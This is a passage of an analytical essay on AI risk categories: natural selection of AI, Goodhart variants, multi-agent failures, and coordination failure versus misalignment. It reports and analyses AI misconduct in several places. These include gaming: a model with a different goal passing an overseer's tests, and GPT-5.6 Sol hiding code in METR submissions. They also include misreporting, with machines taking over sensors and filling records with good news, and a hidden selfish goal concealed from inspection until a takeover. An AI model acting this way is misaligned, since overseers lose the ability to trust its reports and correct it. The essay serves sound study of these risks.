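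Hendrycks bases the premise about natural selection on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, and they could pass through millions of generations in a human lifetime. Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of kindness in nature would make AI systems kind to people, because people will eventually have little to offer in return for favors, and AI systems are more closely related to each other than to us.

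He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read, while later systems learned in ways that nobody fully understands. But this is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, because the newer methods worked far better and a single laboratory with no competitors would probably have adopted them too.

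The Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments when a formal model would have been useful, since biology and economics have many such models. The Price equation suggests that a model would have to determine whether selfishness has a positive or negative covariance with growth. Lewontin's conditions ensure that some trait will spread, but they don't answer that question.

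Boudry and Friederich make this their main objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Natural selection produces selfishness when nobody chooses who reproduces. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich consider domestication a better comparison. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers fits this reading. Browsers evolved quickly under fierce competition, and tabs, pop-up blockers and better security spread because users wanted them.

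In a simple model, the spread of selfish AI systems depends heavily on how often people detect them. Suppose selfish systems start with half the market and would spread 5 percent faster than honest ones each period if left alone. Their share stays at half if people detect and withdraw about 4.8 percent of them per period. After 60 periods, it falls to about 3 percent if people withdraw 10 percent per period, but rises to about 85 percent if they withdraw only 2 percent.

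Boudry and Friederich have some evidence that markets can be on the safe side of that line. Airlines compete hard and have become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous ones. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. But everyone notices when an airliner crashes. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They reply that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about genes. But those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and an AI system, unlike a potato, might try to pass inspection.

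An AI system might hide its selfishness from its designers. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would do so only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. They say the process would count as Darwinian only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers never reacted. This is a good objection to Hendrycks, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's argument, in which training one system can produce a hidden goal without any generations of competing systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that a catastrophe could happen this way, but set it aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

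They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for money and computing time, selection would be blind again and could favor the ruthless. They call this going feral. Boudry returned to this possibility in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a response to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The three distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous, as viruses are, long before it reached human intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

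Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. The systems would then be doing exactly what their users wanted, and the danger would come from the users and their rivals.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Only some of them involve someone who wants the proxy to fail.

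| Variant | What goes wrong | Can market selection produce it? | Can a single optimizer produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | Yes | Yes |
| Extremal | The usual link breaks at extreme scores | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged | Only if firms change what they do | Yes |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own goal | Yes | Yes, if the AI system has its own goal |

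The **regressional** effect arises because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a score is the sum of true value and random noise, which are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because value and noise have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average. In general, the expected true value is the score multiplied by true value's share of the variance.

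Basketball teams would make this mistake if they picked players by height alone, because height is only part of what makes a good player. The most profitable firms in a market owe their profits partly to luck, and one investor who owned every firm could misjudge them in the same way. This variant is usually mild. The highest score is still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for the noise with Bayes' rule. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. If the noise has three times the variance of true value, a score of 4 implies an expected value of 1. If the noise has half the variance of true value, a score of 3 implies an expected value of 2, so the lower score is the better choice.

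Noise does more damage when extreme errors are common, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* found. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

Suppose half of all options are worth 4 and half are worth nothing, and the score is accurate except for a random 2 percent of options, to which it wrongly adds 10. Someone who accepts any score of at least 4 gets an average value of about 3.9. Someone who insists on at least 10 gets an average of only 2, because every option that passes has an error in its score. Models like this are harder to apply when a system can look for errors, because the errors are then no longer independent of what it chooses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)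 analyzes the problem formally without assuming independence.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy works well over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Height is a useful proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Similarly, sugar was a good guide to nutrition when it was scarce but stopped being one when it became plentiful.

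Garrabrant also gives a geometric example, in which points are scattered in a large circle, mostly near the center and mostly along a line from southwest to northeast. Someone wants a point far to the north but can measure only how far east each point is. The easternmost of a few points is probably well to the north too. But with enough points to choose from, the easternmost will be at the eastern edge of the circle, no further north than the center.

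The robot that drains every attribute its proxy leaves out is a single optimizer, but it has much the same problem as a market in which investors move their money to the fund with the best returns. A fund that earns a little more than the others may be well run, but one that earns ten times as much is more likely to be a fraud.

Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option that scores well, but not so well that it lies far outside ordinary experience. A lone developer can do this, but a firm with rivals may grow more slowly as a result, like the firms that keep a value that makes them less competitive.

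In the **causal** case, two things go together without one causing the other. Basketball players are tall, but practicing basketball doesn't make anyone taller. Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss an AI example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022): if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

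Garrabrant notes that this failure disappears if someone only chooses among existing cases and doesn't change them. A market that only sorted existing firms could not produce it. It appears when firms copy visible habits of successful rivals, such as an expensive headquarters, that did not contribute to their success. In the Price equation, this copying belongs to the term for changes inside firms.

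In the **adversarial** case, another agent with a different goal makes that goal coincide with the proxy. For example, players who want to join a professional team might lie about their height. Rat farmers in Hanoi similarly bred rats for their tails.

A market has many such agents, but one AI system and one overseer are enough. Suppose an overseer gives two models 100 test tasks and will use the one with the higher score. One model shares the overseer's goal but misunderstands four tasks, so it scores 96. The other has a different goal, but it studies what the overseer likes in order to pass and scores 100. The overseer therefore chooses the model with the wrong goal. Garrabrant uses the same terms to describe a superintelligence that turns on its makers. People want an AI that does what they want forever, but they can observe only whether it does so while it is too weak to take over. An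 AI with any other goal has a reason to pass that test.

The overseer in this example could represent all of humanity, so the harm fails the single-actor test. It passes the aligned-systems test because a model that did what the overseer wanted would not game the tasks.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failures in their experiments, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, but they warned that later models might be. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to do this when it hid code in its submissions to METR's tests, though that doesn't show that it had a lasting goal of its own.

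### Failures that need several agents

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extended the list to cases where an agent that could have done well ends up worse off because of what other agents do.

*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system past a limit that none would have reached alone. Suppose ten fleets each take 8,000 tons of fish from different regions, and the whole stock collapses if the total catch exceeds 75,000 tons. Each fleet sees plenty of fish until the collapse. Manheim also mentions two programs on Amazon that each used a simple rule to set a price based on the other's, which drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. The same thing could have happened if one careless owner had run both programs.

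Manheim uses the term *coordination failure* for cases where agents clash although their goals are compatible. For example, two laboratories that want to cure the same disease might each have $10 million and bid for shares of the same scarce equipment. If each bids $4 million, they split the equipment and each has $6 million left for research. If each had bid $1 million, they would have split it the same way and each kept $9 million. A single owner of both laboratories would avoid this waste because it would not bid against itself.

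The other three failures involve an opponent. In *adversarial optimization*, the opponent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the world. For example, Enron, an American energy company, legally timed maintenance at power plants to move the prices set by an automated electricity market. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence. In *goal co-option*, the opponent tampers with the computer the victim runs on, for example by changing the reward or the labels on the training data.

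Manheim mostly has hostile companies and hackers in mind, but an AI system could do all three to its own overseers. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story took over the sensors and filled the records with good news, which combines spoofing with co-option.

Manheim warns that some remedies for a single optimizer don't carry over to these cases. An AI system that picks at random from its better options, instead of always taking the best one, is less likely to push a proxy to a disastrous extreme. But it has no extra protection against an opponent that controls what it sees, because the opponent may have wanted it to consider all of those options.

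## Whether coordination failure is the right category

Manheim used "coordination failure" only for agents that clash although their goals are compatible. People who apply the term to an economy run by AI systems often mean something much broader, and others treat the same economy as a case of misalignment. Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to show what happens if people fail to align AI systems. Yet *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists Part I of that post among the risks with structural causes, because competent people with no bad intentions hand over control to stay competitive.

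### Four ways of sorting

Two classifications from 2025 add to those by Zwetsloot and Dafoe and by Critch and Russell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of AI systems can fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

| Classification | Sorting question | Where a proxy-optimizing AI economy falls |
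|---|---|---|
| **Zwetsloot and Dafoe** | Would the risk stay the same if any one agent behaved differently? | Structure if competition forces companies to delegate; accident if one company's system goes wrong |
| **Critch and Russell** | Is one unified group mainly accountable, and did it expect or intend harm? | Diffusion of responsibility if there are many companies; other types if there is one |
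| **Hammond and colleagues** | Do the agents share goals, and do people want them to cooperate? | Conflict if rivalry does the harm; out of scope if a single system would do the same |
| **Kulveit and colleagues** | Does a societal system still give people what they want, and what keeps it doing so? | Misaligned economy |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide. They also cite the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped to start and widen the war.

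Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective on risks rather than a category of them. An engineer's mistake can also have structural causes, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk.

Critch and Russell classify the Production Web as diffusion of responsibility, but they put similar failures in other categories when one company is to blame. In one of their stories, a company sells software that helps governments negotiate, and trains it to increase user engagement as a proxy for good performance. The software pleases staff by settling small disputes, while the agreements between governments grow so complex that nobody can manage them without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell classify this outcome as "worse than expected" because the company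 meant well. In another story, a company's automated tests find that it gains users when its customers cause each other problems that only its products can solve. Some employees object, but the company is making too much money to change course, so Critch and Russell call this willful indifference.

If twenty companies had sold the negotiating software and none were mainly accountable, the first story would instead count as diffusion of responsibility, even if the measure, the training and the wars were the same. Sorting stories by accountability helps regulators decide whom to watch, but it doesn't explain why the software failed.

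Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. For example, they trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In *conflict*, agents whose goals only partly overlap end up with less than they could all have had. The best language model in one set of tests kept a shared fishery, pasture or river usable only 54 percent of the time. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as price fixing.

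They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, such as alignment, though they don't call it less important. In a proxy-optimizing economy, they would therefore cover a race between companies to drop human oversight, but not a company that ruins its own product by chasing a bad measure. They also draw the line differently from the single-actor test, which is based on the number of people involved rather than the number of AI systems. For example, the two cars that block the ambulance are separate AI systems, but one company could own both.

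Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies. They think the economy serves people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because it depends on their labor and spending. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, companies and governments could neglect people, as some governments that live on oil revenue already do. This is a separate cause of neglect, because a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can neglect them even without a foreign rival or a misleading measure.

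They add that society could drift away from human interests while each AI system follows the "local specification of its goals". This doesn't show that well-aligned systems would produce the same drift, because a system can follow its local specification and still horrify its owner, as one that maximizes weekly deliveries of car seats would.

### A coordination failure by definition

The simplest reason to call an outcome a coordination failure is that everyone would have agreed to avoid it. Hammond and colleagues define conflict almost as broadly, as any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone. Such a definition is useful because it implies that there is a bargain to look for. Critch's successionists, who would accept human extinction, might refuse any bargain. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that even tense rivals have cooperated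 once their leaders saw a shared risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The definition also covers disasters that nobody foresees. Suppose 100 villagers drink from a well without knowing that it contains arsenic. Had they known, all of them would have agreed to stop. But they needed someone to test the water, not a way to coordinate, since any villager could have stopped alone and a hermit with the same well would have been poisoned too.

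A stricter definition requires that no actor can escape the outcome alone, which rules out the well. This definition still includes some failures of knowledge. If twenty laboratories are about to build the same dangerous AI system and none of them suspects the danger, no laboratory can prevent the disaster by stopping alone. An agreement to stop would prevent it, but they have no reason to seek one until somebody discovers the danger.

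### Rivalry as the cause

A stronger claim is that rivalry causes the outcome. The best argument for it is Critch's point that the outcome stays the same whichever companies take part, so a better chief executive or engineer at one of them makes little difference. This explains why harm can continue for years after everyone has recognized it, which ignorance alone can't explain.

Whoever makes this claim has to account for the failures that need no rivals, such as the owner with the misleading gauge and the models that cheat in training. It is also easy to mistake a widespread error for rivalry. Suppose ten hospitals in ten distant towns each train a program to shorten patients' stays, because a short stay usually means a quick recovery, and each program learns to send people home too early. A hospital that corrects its program protects only a tenth of the patients, so changing one agent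 leaves most of the risk in place. But the hospitals don't compete, and a single owner of all ten could have made the same mistake ten times. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim that all structural risk comes from rivalry.)

A further difficulty is explaining why people don't push back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although conflict and organized resistance have often changed how people use a technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

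This is a fair criticism of any account that makes competition sound inescapable, and the pauses of 2026 were pushback of a kind. But Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect resistance to weaken. Companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the state protects people by paying them an income, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Jedlička has shown that resistance could change the outcome, but not that it would be strong enough to do so.

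Rivalry can also be one of several causes of a disaster. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines two countries whose detection systems automatically answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. Critch says this is both an accident and the result of a harmful process, because the war needed the malfunction and the standing threat. If false alarms had a 1 percent chance each year of starting such a war, the risk over 50 years would be about 39 percent. Making false alarms ten times rarer would cut that to about 5 percent, while an agreement to disconnect the automatic response would prevent false alarms from starting a war in this way.

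Critch also quotes a similar case from AI Impacts, a research group. Bob, a businessman, gets a thriving company by using an AI system that will eventually control the future. This outcome is bad for everyone else, and it happens only if Bob misuses the system and the system is misaligned. When a harm needs two conditions, removing either prevents it, so it is more useful to ask which is easier to remove than to argue over which is the real cause.

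### Agreement as the remedy

Policymakers might not care about causes. They could call the danger a coordination problem because an agreement would prevent it, and often it would. If every government and company agreed to stop building more powerful AI until they understood it, they would avoid the disasters in most of these stories. This view is also practical, because people who disagree about the cause can sign the same treaty.

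But an agreement can prevent a harm that rivalry didn't cause, simply because united actors could wait. A worldwide agreement never to fly would have prevented every plane crash, including those caused by a cracked wing, but that doesn't mean competition between airlines cracked the wings. Mistaking rivalry for the cause matters when the waiting ends, because airlines that agreed to stay on the ground for a year and then flew the same planes would have the same crashes a year later.

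In 2019, Shulman wanted Christiano to say plainly that AI systems could end up controlling armies that even a united humanity couldn't defeat. Christiano worried that stressing this would make "unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money people give up to keep the limits, the more they gain by getting around them.

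The agreement people would make if they knew everything also differs from the one they will make now. In Christiano's first story, intellectuals honestly disagree about whether the world is in a good state. They would need better information before they had anything to agree on.

### The opposite error

People who call everything misalignment make a similar mistake. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. By that definition, even an arms race fought with swords, without any AI, is misaligned. This is true but uninformative, like calling the poisoned well a coordination failure. Kulveit and colleagues do explain the causes they have in mind, but a reader who remembers only the word "misalignment" may look for a faulty machine.

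Such a reader would miss why people deploy systems they distrust. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Better information about the weapons' faults wouldn't remove that reason to adopt them, because Work already expected the faults.

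A business can face the same choice. Suppose two companies each earn 100 a year, and each owns an AI system with a known fault. A company that switches on its system takes 30 from a rival that hasn't, but has a 10 percent chance of losing 200, an average loss of 20.

| Average earnings (company A, company B) | B leaves its system off | B switches its system on |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its system off** | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
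| **A switches its system on** | 110, 70 | 80, 80 |

Each company earns 10 more by switching on its system, whatever the other does, so both switch on and end up with 80 instead of 100. Repairing the fault would solve the problem, and so would a binding agreement to wait. But the fault doesn't explain why two well-informed companies switched their systems on. Someone who saw only the fault might publish a more detailed report on it, but that wouldn't change either company's decision.

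A sound AI system can also lose to a worse one. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, perhaps until they can't compete at all. One AI medical adviser might take a day because it checks its answers with a doctor, while a rival answers in a minute. If patients can't judge the advice, many will choose the faster adviser. Even if researchers perfected the careful one, it would still lose customers unless patients learned to recognize good advice or a law required the check.

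This doesn't always happen. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which AI agents played a repeated game about sharing and passed successful strategies on to the next generation. Agents running on Claude kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Those running on GPT-4 started at about 70 percent and declined, and those running on Gemini often stayed below 60. So the same pressure can affect models quite differently. But each population ran on a single model, so the experiment can't show whether the cooperative agents would have survived among less cooperative ones.

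Finally, a system can do exactly what its user wants at other people's expense. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If each restaurant has 40 tables, the first 40 users reserve every table in town, and everyone else has to wait for cancellations. These assistants satisfy their users, so they count as misaligned only if we judge them by what the whole town wants. A fee for late cancellations would probably help more than further training.

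Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to reduce miscoordination, since agents with the same goal only need to communicate and predict each other better. But where goals differ, the same abilities can make the outcome worse, because each agent gets better at pursuing its own side's advantage.

### What follows from a category

In 2019 Wei Dai pressed Christiano on what such labels are for. Commenting on Christiano's post, he listed five dangers that he thought its story left out or played down:

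- AI-powered persuasion makes all humans effectively insane.
- Groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs and build "utopias" that are terrible or that waste most of what was possible.
- AIs coordinate so well that some countries let one AI run their whole economy, and it later turns on humanity.
- AIs fix a mistaken version of human values in place, because fixed values make it easier for AIs to merge.
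- A single AI takes over suddenly, as in the older stories.

Christiano classed the single AI running an economy and the sudden takeover as factors that make his scenario worse. He called the other three different problems, not related to intent alignment as such. Wei Dai would have classed two of the five the other way round. He saw AIs' advantage in coordinating as a separate problem from intent alignment, and mass persuasion as an extreme case of getting what we can measure, which was Christiano's own subject. He then asked whether the category should change what people do, but the exchange ends without an answer.

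Christiano had written earlier that solving intent alignment might let people build AI systems that help with the other problems. On that view, alignment research could still help with a problem even if it is classed as a different one. Wei Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story and take it for the main danger, or the only one.

His example of mass persuasion shows when the category should affect the choice of remedy. Suppose media companies train AI systems to hold people's attention, and the systems learn that frightening nonsense works best. A single owner of all the companies could make the same mistake, so the companies need a better measure than attention, whether or not they compete. Suppose instead that two governments each flood the other's population with AI-written propaganda, and each would stop if the other did. Their systems are working as intended, and making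 them follow instructions more closely would only make the propaganda more effective. The governments need an agreement and a way to check that both are keeping it. The public might see the same frightening nonsense in both cases, so people would have to find out who was producing it and why before choosing a remedy.
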